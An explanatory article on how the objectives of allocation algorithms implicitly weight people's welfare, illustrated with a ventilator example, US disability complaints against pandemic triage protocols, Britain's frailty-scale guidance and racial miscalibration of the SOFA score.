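# How an AI optimizer's objectives can encode whose welfare counts

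## How can an objective weigh people when nobody wrote down any weights?

Hospitals, transplant services, insurers and welfare agencies often have less to give than people need, and many of them use algorithms to help decide who comes first. These algorithms may rank patients for a donated liver, select people for extra nursing care, or rank households for a cash benefit. Many of them work by optimization. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break an optimization problem into a decision (the options open to whoever runs the system), constraints (the limits on those options) and an objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize). If a hospital has two ventilators and three patients, the decision is which patients get one and the constraint is that there are only two. Somebody still has to choose the objective by saying what the hospital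 is trying to maximize, and Laufer and colleagues point out that this step immediately brings in value judgements.

A designer can make those judgements without mentioning any group of people. Even someone who has never thought about disability, age or race can write an objective that counts one person's recovery half as much as another's. The difference arises mostly from arithmetic, which takes a few terms to explain.

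### What designers want and what they can measure

A construct is what designers want to measure, such as the whole benefit of a transplant. Databases don't record such constructs, so designers choose a target, which is a measurable outcome that a model learns to predict or that designers use to compute a score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to find "good" employees. The company could define a good employee as one who sells the most, or as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and the trains are unreliable, the second definition ranks them lower even when they do the job better.

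A proxy is a recorded variable used in place of one that is hard to measure. Income can serve as a proxy for socioeconomic status, but it misses wealth, education and occupation. The target a model is trained to predict is very often a proxy, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many of the known harms of algorithms to a mismatch between the concept of interest and what is measured in its place. Training on more records does not fix a poor target, as the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out; it only makes the model better at predicting that target.

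Benefit is how much better off a person is likely to be with the resource than without it. It differs from need: a patient who will die with or without a ventilator has great need but gets no benefit from the machine. Designers still often rank by need because predicting who is at risk is easier than predicting what difference an intervention will make. For this reason, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares the two approaches.

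### The welfare sum

Most of the objectives at issue fit one general form:

total welfare = sum over people of (weight × benefit)

or, in symbols, W = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ. Here b is a person's benefit and w is that person's welfare weight, the factor by which the objective multiplies one person's benefit relative to another's. At a weight of 2 the benefit counts double, and at 0 it does not count. Economists use this form routinely. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, write it for households in an anti-poverty programme, and *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) uses it for organs. The organ paper also contains a proof that, in its model, the best rule is a fixed priority index for any set of nonnegative weights. So two organ systems with quite different weights can have the same structure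 and differ only in the numbers.

When designers write no weights, every w equals 1. This treats people equally in one sense, but the 1 applies to a unit of benefit, and somebody chose that unit. The shape of the formula also affects how much each person's gains count. Unweighted Nash welfare, a common objective, adds up the logarithms of people's outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. An extra $100 for somebody with an income of $1,000 therefore raises the total nearly ten times as much as it would for somebody with $10,000, even though both have a weight of 1.

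An ordinary machine learning model that minimizes its prediction loss also maximizes welfare under some particular set of weights, according to *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019), and an analyst can work backwards from the model's decisions to find weights that would support them. Such implied weights are inferred from what a system does, whether or not anyone chose them. A ranking does not reveal the weights by itself, because the analyst also has to know how much each person would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with a programme that puts poor households first. The programme may weight the poor more heavily, but it may also weight everybody equally if the poor gain more from it, or even weight the rich more heavily if the poor gain very much more.

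### Two ventilators, three patients

The unit used to measure benefit can greatly affect which patients an objective favors. In an invented case, a hospital has two free ventilators and three patients who need one. Patient A is likely to live for decades after recovery. Patient B has a muscle disease, and patient C is 70 years old. One possible unit is survival gain, the increase in the chance of survival that the ventilator brings. Another is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a quality score, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Researchers' methods for setting these scores are disputed.

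| Patient | Survival gain | Years of life afterwards | Quality score | Ventilator days | Lives | Life-years | QALYs | Lives per ventilator day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 0.05 |
| B (muscle disease) | 0.6 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 6.0 | 0.03 |
| C (aged 70) | 0.7 | 12 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 6.72 | 0.07 |
| Who gets a ventilator | | | | | C and B | A and B | A and C | C and A |

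The last four columns are possible objectives. Expected lives are the survival gain. Multiplying by the years afterwards gives life-years, and multiplying again by the quality score gives QALYs. The final column divides expected lives by the days on the machine. These objectives use familiar considerations. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, discuss the chance of survival, the duration of treatment, and the length and quality of life as things a utilitarian would consider when allocating ventilators.

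No formula in the table has a term for disability, but B goes without a ventilator under two of the four, for unrelated reasons. Under QALYs, B narrowly loses to C because of a quality score of 0.5; any score above 0.56 would put B ahead. Under lives per ventilator day, B loses because B needs a ventilator for 20 days. If B needed fewer than 12, B would displace A. A goes without a ventilator when the hospital counts lives, and C goes without one when it counts life-years.

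The weights become visible when all four objectives are expressed per expected life saved. Counting lives gives A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 1. Counting life-years gives them 50, 20 and 12, and counting QALYs gives 45, 10 and 9.6. Dividing by ventilator days gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, so saving B counts half as much as saving A or C. Nobody had to choose these weights, because they come from multiplying and dividing the columns.

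No objective in the table weights people equally in every unit, so counting lives is not an unweighted baseline that the others distort. It gives each person the same total weight, whether they have twelve expected years left, like C, or fifty, like A. Each of C's years therefore counts a little over four times as much as each of A's.

The real disagreement is over what equality applies to. Savulescu and colleagues hold that favouring the patient with more years ahead is not unfair discrimination, because a year of full-quality life has the same value at any age and age only indicates how many years are at stake. They apply equality to years of life, whereas a disability lawyer is more likely to apply it to people and ask whether each patient has an equal chance at the same benefit. Both sides can accept every figure in the table. Medical practice also varies with circumstances. *Endogenous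 Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from the observation that crisis standards of care, the rules for deciding who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone, call for the greatest total benefit, whereas ordinary care gives relatively more priority to whoever is worst off. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) describes the choice of parameters in a welfare function as a moral judgement about equity and efficiency, and recommends that designers involve the people it affects.

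### Where the weights come in

The table, with small changes, shows seven routes by which weights enter an objective.

- The unit counted. Moving from lives to life-years raises A's weight relative to C's from 1 to more than 4.

- The time horizon. Suppose the hospital counts life-years but stops at five, much as the British liver-transplant score does, on the account of Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The scores become 2.5 for A, 3.0 for B and 3.5 for C, and A drops from first place to last. A gets a ventilator only if the horizon is longer than 16.8 years.

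- The proxy. Some American health systems rank patients for extra care by predicted cost, as a stand-in for illness. Jacobs and Wallach note that patients with the same needs and worse access to care run up lower costs. If one of two equally ill people costs two-thirds as much as the other, a score built on cost gives that person two-thirds of the weight.

- The cost term. Dividing by ventilator days halves B's weight. The case for doing so is that one patient on a machine for four weeks may take the place of four who need a week each. The case against comes from Wolf and Hensel (2011), in *Valuing lives*: the criterion looks neutral, but some disabled people need longer on a ventilator to get the same result.

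- The exclusion list. A patient on the list has a weight of zero, and no benefit is large enough to survive multiplication by zero. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, found such lists in the written procedures of 11 US states. In five of those states the listed conditions would kill the patient almost at once, so the true benefit was near zero anyway. A list that named B's muscle disease would drop B under all four objectives.

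- Who is missing from the data. If a model has seen few patients like B, it may misjudge B's survival gain. An estimate below 0.5 in place of the true 0.6 would cost B the ventilator even when the hospital counts only lives. Health records rarely hold disability as a structured field, and many heart-disease trials apply criteria that keep disabled people out, according to *Navigating a new era in cardiovascular disease epidemiology*.

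- How many people's preferences the designers combine, and whose. Suppose B's quality score is the average of ten people's ratings, and that raters who have the disease say 0.9 while the others say 0.5. With one such rater among the ten the average is 0.54 and C gets the ventilator. With two it is 0.58 and B does.

The last route still applies when designers set out to make the weights explicit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that asks stakeholders how they trade off six system-wide objectives, including life-years gained per donor and miles per donor, and builds an allocation policy from the answers. This makes the weights visible, which is a gain, but they are still the weights of the people who answered. Laufer and colleagues warn that an optimization that leaves out some parties' goals can serve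 narrow interests, and Wolf and Hensel cite considerable evidence that people without disabilities underrate life with a disability.

### Why the list of inputs does not help

Narayanan and colleagues argue that an algorithm's target is often more important to know than its inputs, and that deleting sensitive variables such as age or race from the inputs is usually ineffective and often makes matters worse. Yet people who want to know whether an algorithm is fair tend to ask about its inputs, and public communications about the British liver score prominently list the 28 facts about donor and patient that it uses.

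The ventilator table supports them. All four objectives can be computed from the same inputs (survival gain, years, quality, days), so a reader who has only the list of inputs cannot tell which two patients will get a ventilator. B's diagnosis is not among the inputs, so deleting it from the hospital's records would change none of the scores. An input list can show that a system uses a person's age, but not whether being older raises or lowers the score, or by how much.

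There is good evidence of the same effect in real data. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that selects patients for extra care without using race. They also trained their own models on the hospital's data, again without race, and varied the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models' predictions were highly correlated, and any of the targets would have been a defensible measure of who stood to benefit.

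The place to look for the weights is the objective, but companies seldom publish theirs. Triage, which means sorting patients by priority when there isn't enough treatment for everyone, is an exception because states wrote its rules down and argued over them in public. Ennis and colleagues found 32 step-by-step state procedures in force in the United States in June 2023. By then, the federal civil rights office had handled discrimination complaints against the plans of at least five states. Twelve states revised or withdrew their plans during the year and a half of the search. New York's ventilator guidelines date back to a 2007 draft. Han and Koch (2020) explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that the state revised it in 2015 partly to reflect the public's values.

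## What did disability complaints change in pandemic triage protocols?

When Covid-19 reached the United States, some of Alabama's state web pages still carried the state's 2010 ventilator protocol, *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency*. Its stated aim was to give "the maximum number of patients their best chance of survival", and it had three tiers. In the first, once the governor declared an emergency, every hospital would stop offering ventilators to patients with conditions on a list. In the second, if ventilators were still short, a hospital could take patients with those conditions off ventilators they were already using. In the third, it could add conditions to the list or restrict treatment for other groups, possibly by age.

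Some entries on the list describe patients who would probably die anyway, such as people with burns over more than 60 per cent of the body. That explanation is harder to apply to the neurological entry, which describes people with "severe or profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". An intellectual disability does not stop a ventilator from working, and the same paragraph puts the average life expectancy of people with intellectual disabilities in the seventh decade. The reason is probably in the protocol's introduction, which bases priority partly on whether survival "will produce a functional recovery". A hospital that follows this maximizes the number of patients who can function at a certain level afterwards, rather than the number who survive, and people who were below that level before they fell ill may not count at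 all.

The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc of the United States filed a complaint on 24 March 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. They sent it to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces discrimination law in federally funded health programmes. They described the protocol as an order to refuse ventilators to people with these disabilities. Its wording is less definite, since under the neurological entry, doctors should also go by function and expected recovery "rather than by diagnosis". Still, a doctor with too few ventilators would have had little reason to give one to an "unlikely candidate".

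Four days later the office issued HHS's bulletin *Civil Rights, HIPAA, and the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). The office wrote that hospitals should not deny disabled people care because of stereotypes, "assessments of quality of life" or judgements about their relative worth, and should assess each patient individually on the best available objective medical evidence. Roger Severino, the office's director, added that civil rights laws protect every life from "ruthless utilitarianism". However, the bulletin does not stop hospitals from ranking patients by their chance of survival, as many utilitarians would have them do.

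Alabama settled on 8 April, agreeing to remove all links to the 2010 criteria, announce that they were not in effect, and keep similar disability clauses and fixed age cutoffs out of future guidelines, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). The state had already issued new guidelines in February, but it was unclear whether hospitals could still apply parts of the old criteria under them. In the Center for Public Representation's *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy and Issues Directive About Non-Discrimination* (2020), the complainants' lawyers pointed out that the new guidelines ruled out discrimination but didn't explain how hospitals should ration ventilators. Alabama had therefore dropped one objective without adopting another, and two weeks after the settlement the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program (2020) was still asking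 the governor for specific rules.

### From Pennsylvania to Arizona

Pennsylvania's guidelines used a score that lowered a patient's priority for certain impairments. This reduced those patients' weight in the welfare sum, whereas Alabama's list had set some people's weight to zero. Disability Rights Pennsylvania and other groups complained on 3 April 2020. By 16 April, the state had removed the criteria that automatically lowered priority for particular disabilities and had required individual assessments, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020).

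The Tennessee case went further. The state's 2016 guidance excluded people with advanced neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily living or long-term ventilation, people with metastatic cancer, and some people with dementia or brain injuries. Disability Rights Tennessee's *Complaint of Erin Brady Worsham, Jean Marie Lawrence, Toni Corbin* (2020) describes some of those affected, including Lawrence, who has muscular dystrophy and was working 40 hours a week while using a ventilator for 12 to 20 hours a day. Tennessee removed the exclusions. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) lists four other changes the state made, which concern life expectancy, resource use, scoring tools and patients' own ventilators. The Arc's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* describes Tennessee as the first state to explicitly drop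 longer-term survival from treatment decisions.

In Utah, the Disability Law Center (2020) and Jodi Hansen, on behalf of Jacob Hansen, filed a complaint challenging the scoring tools and the exclusions for neuromuscular disease, dementia and cystic fibrosis. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah* (2020), the state made the same five changes in August 2020 and also barred hospitals from imposing blanket do-not-resuscitate policies or pressing patients to forgo treatment. Without the ban on pressure, a hospital could keep a patient out of the ranking by getting them to refuse treatment. Utah also dropped an age cutoff of 90 in April and an age-based tiebreaker in November, according to the Utah Commission on Aging's *Utah health care standards*.

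A complaint alleged that North Carolina's plan gave disabled people lower priority for lifesaving care. The complainants were Disability Rights North Carolina and The Arc of North Carolina, according to the former's *NC Increases COVID-19 Medical Rationing Protections for Disabled Patients* (2021). In Texas, advocacy groups worked with the federal office and two regional health bodies, including the North Texas Mass Critical Care Guidelines Task Force, to revise the regional guidelines, according to the Center for Public Representation's *COVID-19 medical rationing*. HHS announced both outcomes on 14 January 2021. The terms, quoted in the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care*, are almost the same as Utah's.

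Arizona activated its standards on 29 June 2020, and the Arizona Center for Disability Law (2020), three other organizations and two individuals filed their complaint on 17 July. Arizona's system gave patients points that lowered their priority, and patients whom doctors thought unlikely to survive one year or five years got more points. If several patients needed the same machine, hospitals could also consider their opportunity to experience "life stages", which favours the young. In May 2021, the state agreed to change the standards. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021), this was the federal office's tenth deal over alleged disability discrimination during the pandemic.

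### What each clause did to the objective

The contested clauses entered the calculation at different points.

| Clause | What it did | Fix adopted |
|---|---|---|
| List of excluded conditions | Gave some patients a weight of zero, whatever their benefit | Individual assessment on the best available objective medical evidence |
| Quality-of-life judgement | Reduced the value of saving people with lower expected function | No denial of care because of quality of life or "worth" |
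| Long-term life expectancy | Counted future years, or survival at one or five years, as well as immediate survival | Only short-term survival counts |
| Expected resource use | Reduced the priority of patients who needed more care or longer care | No ranking by intensity or duration of need |
| Reassigning a patient's own ventilator | Added the patient's machine to the shared supply | Hospitals may not reallocate it |
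| Standing disability scored as acute illness | Understated the patient's chance of survival | Reasonable modifications to the score |

Tennessee, Utah, North Carolina, North Texas and Arizona adopted the last four fixes, though the wording differs. Tennessee barred hospitals from considering resource use "on the basis of age or disability", whereas Utah and Arizona barred them from considering it at all. Read literally, Tennessee's rule still lets a hospital pass over a patient who needs a long stay for a reason other than age or disability.

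The clause on personal ventilators changed a constraint but not the objective. The Tennessee Department of Health's revised *Guidance for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Resources* (2020) defines a personal ventilator as one that a patient brings to the hospital to continue using for a disability. SDAHO's *SD Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) later included the same protection in South Dakota.

Scoring a disability as acute illness is the least obvious of these problems. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 for failure, and triage officers use the total to predict death in hospital. Tennessee's revised text gives the highest priority for admission to patients with 1 to 7 points, intermediate priority to those with 8 to 11, and low priority to those above 11. Patients with a score of 0 also get low priority because they will probably survive without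 treatment, so the ranking reflects benefit as well as need.

One of the six components of the SOFA score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to measure acute brain injury from eye opening, speech and movement. Joseph Zachary, one of the Arizona complainants, has cerebral palsy, does not speak and cannot make purposeful movements. An alert patient with similar disabilities could get 4 points on the coma scale for opening the eyes, 1 for giving no verbal response and at most 4 for movement. That total of 6 to 9 adds 3 points to the SOFA score before any illness. If Covid-19 then adds 5 points, the score is 8 instead of 5, and the patient drops from the highest priority band to the intermediate one. If it adds 9, the score is 12, and Tennessee's flowchart leads to discharge or palliative care.

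A disability can distort other components of the score in the same way. The Arizona complainants mention chronically low platelets in a person with rheumatoid arthritis, high bilirubin in people with sickle cell anaemia and low blood pressure after a spinal cord injury. They wanted hospitals to correct the score for such conditions, and named five states that had already adopted language to that effect. Tennessee's text gives the coma scale as its example but has no table of adjustments, so two doctors could subtract different numbers of points for the same patient. Correcting for disability also leaves other errors in the score, such as the overestimation of deaths among Black patients that the Network for Public Health Law mentions.

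### The Clinical Frailty Scale in Britain

A similar problem arose in Britain with a different score. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, published its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* on critical care just before 23 March 2020. Hospitals were to assess every adult with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which rates people partly by how much help they need in daily life. The guideline's flowchart separated patients who scored below 5 from "more frail" patients who scored 5 or above, as a step towards deciding whether critical care was appropriate.

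The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the emails that followed in *Correspondence with NICE re. Clinical Frailty Score* (2024). On the Monday, the National Autistic Society objected that the scale's criteria include needing help with finances, cooking and dressing. Many autistic people need such help without being frail. Mencap, a charity for people with learning disabilities, feared that people who needed daily support would score 5, 6 or 7 and that doctors would make adverse decisions about their treatment.

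Paul Chrisp, who directed NICE's Centre for Guidelines, first replied that disabled people should not be at "an automatic disadvantage", and by that evening had promised a change. The next morning Chrisp explained that NICE had skipped some of its usual steps because it had to produce the guidelines quickly, and that it was working out how to include an equality impact assessment in future. On 25 March Chrisp wrote to both charities that the effect on the people they represented "was not intended". The letter is unusually direct evidence that a scoring rule can lower a group's priority without anyone meaning it to.

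The amended guideline told hospitals not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and to assess them individually instead. NICE (2020) clarified the wording again on 31 March, and Mencap (2020) describes the revised rule as excluding everyone under 65 from use of the scale. Accounts differ on what caused the change. NICE mentions the concerns of patient groups and new advice from the health service's own frailty network, while the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen credits a proposed court challenge (*NICE amends Covid-19 critical care guideline after judicial review challenge*).

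The campaigners objected partly to the scale's use as a predictor. The chair of the Down Syndrome Research Foundation UK (2020) said there was no evidence that it would identify who in these groups would benefit most from critical care. If so, NICE lost no predictive accuracy by withdrawing it for them. But individual assessment leaves more to each doctor's judgement, and Reverse Rett, a charity for people with Rett syndrome, remained "highly concerned" after the amendments (*Rett Syndrome and access to critical care during the COVID-19 crisis*, 2020).

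### What the revisions gave up

Defenders of the original American rules say that a hospital with too few ventilators should save as many lives, or as many years of life, as it can. Alabama's stated aim in 2010 was to maximise the number of survivors, and Tennessee's revised text kept the aim of "saving as many lives as possible". On this view, preferring a patient who will recover sooner or live longer is not a judgement on anyone's disability. Savulescu and colleagues argue that a year of life has the same value at any age, which supports counting years.

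Correcting the SOFA score does not conflict with this aim as long as the correction is accurate. A hospital that removes the coma-scale points from the score of a patient like Zachary will predict survival better and should save more lives. But a standing condition can also make death more likely. Polycystic kidney disease can permanently raise one of the blood measurements in the score, and if damaged kidneys also reduce a patient's chance of surviving Covid-19, removing all the points for that measurement would make the prediction worse. The settlements allow for this by calling for modifications only where accuracy requires them.

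Replacing exclusion lists with individual assessments should also improve prediction in most cases, though a hospital in a crisis may not have time for them. Banning quality-of-life judgements somewhat reduces the number of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) saved, but not the number of lives or life-years.

The ban on considering long-term life expectancy changes the protocol's objective. In the earlier example of two ventilators and three patients, counting life-years gave the ventilators to A and B, saving an expected 37 years of life and 1.1 lives. Ranking by short-term survival gives them to C and B, which raises the expected number of lives saved to 1.3 but lowers the expected years of life to 20.4.

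The Arizona complainants gave two arguments for this ban. The first was that predictions of survival up to five years ahead are unreliable, especially in a crisis. Donna Jeffrey, who has muscular dystrophy, was told at seven that she would not live past 21, and she was 47 when she complained. Cases like hers show that doctors can be badly wrong but not how often, because people who died as predicted could not complain. The second argument was that counting future years disadvantages groups who die younger on average, including Black Americans and people with psychiatric disabilities. More accurate predictions would answer the first argument but not the second, and might make the disadvantage more consistent.

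Ignoring resource use can mean that fewer patients survive. In the same example, two patients like A could share the machine time that B needs, for a combined survival gain of 1.0 instead of 0.6. This loss occurs only while the shortage lasts and other patients are waiting, but better prediction would not remove it. HHS made an equal-access argument for the change, saying that it protects people who need more treatment because of age or disability.

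The rule against taking patients' personal ventilators probably does little to reduce the number of lives saved. Taking a ventilator from someone who cannot breathe without it usually means losing one life to save another. Taking one could save lives on balance only if its owner was likely to die anyway or could manage without it. The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program suggested that people already living on a ventilator may be more likely to survive.

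After these changes, triage protocols still prioritized patients by their chance of short-term survival. The Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) presents this as the only permissible basis for treatment decisions in Arizona. A disabled person whose condition actually makes Covid-19 more deadly can therefore still be among the last to receive treatment.

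### Settlements on paper

These were negotiated settlements, and no court ruled on whether the original protocols were lawful. HHS closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without finding liability, and said in its Utah announcement that early resolution is a voluntary process that does not determine legal liability. In a statement The Arc published after the Tennessee settlement, Alison Barkoff of the Center for Public Representation gave the complainants' view that policies common in many states "constitute illegal disability discrimination". HHS later issued guidance confirming that civil rights laws apply to state crisis standards, and a federal disability rule followed in 2024.

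It is also unclear how many patients the changes affected. Many states never activated their protocols, and Utah's governor did not expect to need the revised one. Arizona did activate its standards, but the complaint says hospitals were prepared to ration ventilators if supplies ran out, and it describes harms that Jeffrey and Zachary feared. The settlements and revised protocols show what hospitals would have been allowed to do, but not whether anyone got a ventilator, or went without one, because the rules had changed.

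## Does a score built only on medical measurements treat groups alike?

After the disability settlements, hospitals could still rank patients by their chance of leaving hospital alive, and most published American protocols estimated that chance with the SOFA score. The score uses bedside checks and laboratory tests and has no entry for race or income. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) explain that protocols used the score because decisions would probably vary widely and unfairly without a standard rule, and because a validated score would direct scarce machines to the patients most likely to survive with them.

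### From six measurements to a priority band

European intensive-care specialists drafted the SOFA score in 1994 and published it in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. They wanted to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) note in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the specialists did not design it to predict deaths.

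| Organ system | Main measurement |
|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and any drugs needed to support it |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear |
| Liver | Bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears |
| Blood clotting | Platelet count |

A patient with 3 points for the lungs, 2 for the kidneys and 1 for circulation scores 6 out of 24. Adding the points gives a point for the kidneys the same weight as a point for the lungs, even if the two affect survival differently.

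Protocols use different cutoffs for their priority bands. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compare three widely imitated systems. Pennsylvania's gives top priority to patients with scores below 6, New York's to those below 8, and Maryland's to those below 9. The patient with 6 points would therefore be in the second band in Pennsylvania but the top band in New York and Maryland.

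### Equal scores, unequal death rates

A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the same real outcomes in every group. In an invented example, a hospital has 200 patients from group X and 200 from group Y, and each patient scores either 4 or 7.

| Score | Patients in each group | Deaths in X with treatment | Deaths in Y with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
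| 7 | 100 | 20 | 8 |

Within each group, patients with a score of 7 die twice as often as patients with a score of 4, so the score ranks them in the right order. Death rates for all 400 patients together also rise as expected, from 7 per cent at a score of 4 to 14 per cent at a score of 7. The problem appears only when X and Y patients compete for a bed. A Y patient with a score of 7 has an 8 per cent risk of dying and loses the bed to an X patient with a score of 4, whose risk is 10 per cent. If there are 200 beds and nobody survives without one, ranking by score saves 186 people, while giving every bed to group Y would save 188. The hospital gives every life the same weight, but it underestimates how much Y patients benefit from a bed.

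Researchers often report a different quality, discrimination, which is how well a score separates patients who die from those who survive. They usually measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. This probability is 0.5 for scores assigned at random and 1 for scores that separate the two perfectly. As the example shows, discrimination can be about equally good in two groups while calibration differs.

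### Deaths by race in hospital records

Miller and colleagues tested calibration on 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and white patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups, and similar shares of each group fell into each score band. Death rates in the top bands differed between the groups, which a check of those shares alone would have missed.

| System | Scores in top band | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
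|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| New York | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The gap remained when Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, and when they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Among patients scoring 9 to 11, however, slightly more Black patients died, though that difference could be chance. The kidney component overstated Black patients' risk, the platelet component understated it, and the other four showed no significant difference.

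To see how many people this might affect, the researchers raised the cutoffs for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed to make death rates among those eligible for treatment match across groups. In a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania system, this change would move 2,601 stays, or 15.6 per cent of Black patients' stays, into the top band.

That figure may be too high. Matching a band's average death rate differs from matching the risk of patients near the cutoff, who compete for the last bed. Subtracting one system's published counts from another's gives death rates of 9.4 per cent for Black patients and 11.1 per cent for white patients among those who scored 6 or 7. At a score of 8, the rate for white patients was 16.6 per cent. On these raw figures, the score overstates Black patients' risk near the cutoff by less than one point.

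*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* also reports that SOFA and two other severity scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. However, there was no consistent ethnic pattern in how well the scores distinguished patients who died from those who survived.

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support, about 90 per cent of them with Covid-19. In the Chicago-area hospitals, a model using SOFA alone overestimated deaths among Black patients, predicting that 23.6 per cent of their episodes of life support would end in death when 20.5 per cent did. It underestimated deaths among white patients, predicting 22.9 per cent when the actual figure was 25.9 per cent.

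This is partly because SOFA ignores age. In the St Louis hospitals, the model predicted death rates of 13 per cent for patients under 40 and 14 per cent for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5 and 31 per cent. Black patients tend to become critically ill younger, so a score that ignores age overstates their risk. When Hermsen and colleagues added age, the prediction for Black patients in Chicago fell to 22.7 per cent, which closed less than a third of the gap.

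### Higher scores without more deaths

Tolchin and colleagues studied 2,320 Covid-19 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System in 2020. About 20 per cent of Black patients and 14 per cent of white patients reached a score of 6 within a day of admission. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance and other illnesses, Black patients' odds of reaching 6 were 49 per cent higher. The system had approved a triage protocol but never activated it. If it had, Black patients would have been more likely to lose priority, though a higher score is not an error if the patient was in more danger.

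*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) looked at deaths in the same health system over almost the same months, so the two studies probably share most of their patients. Among 2,554 people with Covid-19, Black patients again had higher scores, but 11.0 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 14.6 per cent of white patients. After adjustment, neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care differed significantly.

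If one group of patients scores higher than others but dies no more often, its members are on average dying less often than other patients with the same scores. This is evidence that the score is poorly calibrated. Roy and colleagues conclude that triage by SOFA would have denied care to Black patients whose outcomes were similar to white patients'.

Their detailed figures support a narrower conclusion. Among patients who scored below 6, Black patients' odds of death were about half those of white patients. Among patients who scored 6 or more, the odds were almost equal. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk mainly among people who would have had top priority anyway. But only 124 Black patients scored 6 or more, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in that group, in either direction.

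Age again seems to matter. The median age was 62 for Black patients and 75 for white patients, and adjusting for age and other factors removed the difference among low scorers. This helps explain the miscalibration, but it is still a problem because a triage officer who uses SOFA alone does not adjust for these factors.

### An accurate score can still penalize deprivation

In April 2020, a network of six Boston-area hospitals feared running out of intensive care beds and began scoring its patients. The beds did not run out, and nobody used the scores. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) later analysed those of 498 patients. Each patient received 1 to 4 points based on the SOFA score. Patients received 2 or 4 more points for serious underlying illness or, later in the study, if a doctor judged that they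 were likely to die within five years (2 points) or one year (4 points). Patients with 6 points or more would have had the lowest priority. They included 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2 per cent) and 34 of the 419 others (8.1 per cent).

The researchers then modelled a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone who lost a ventilator would die. If only patients in the top band had received ventilators, 18 of the 41 Black patients (43.9 per cent) would have died in addition to those who did, compared with 58 of the 203 other patients (28.6 per cent). With a looser cutoff that also admitted the middle band, the figures were 4.9 and 3.0 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The numbers are small, and the main finding rests on 12 people.

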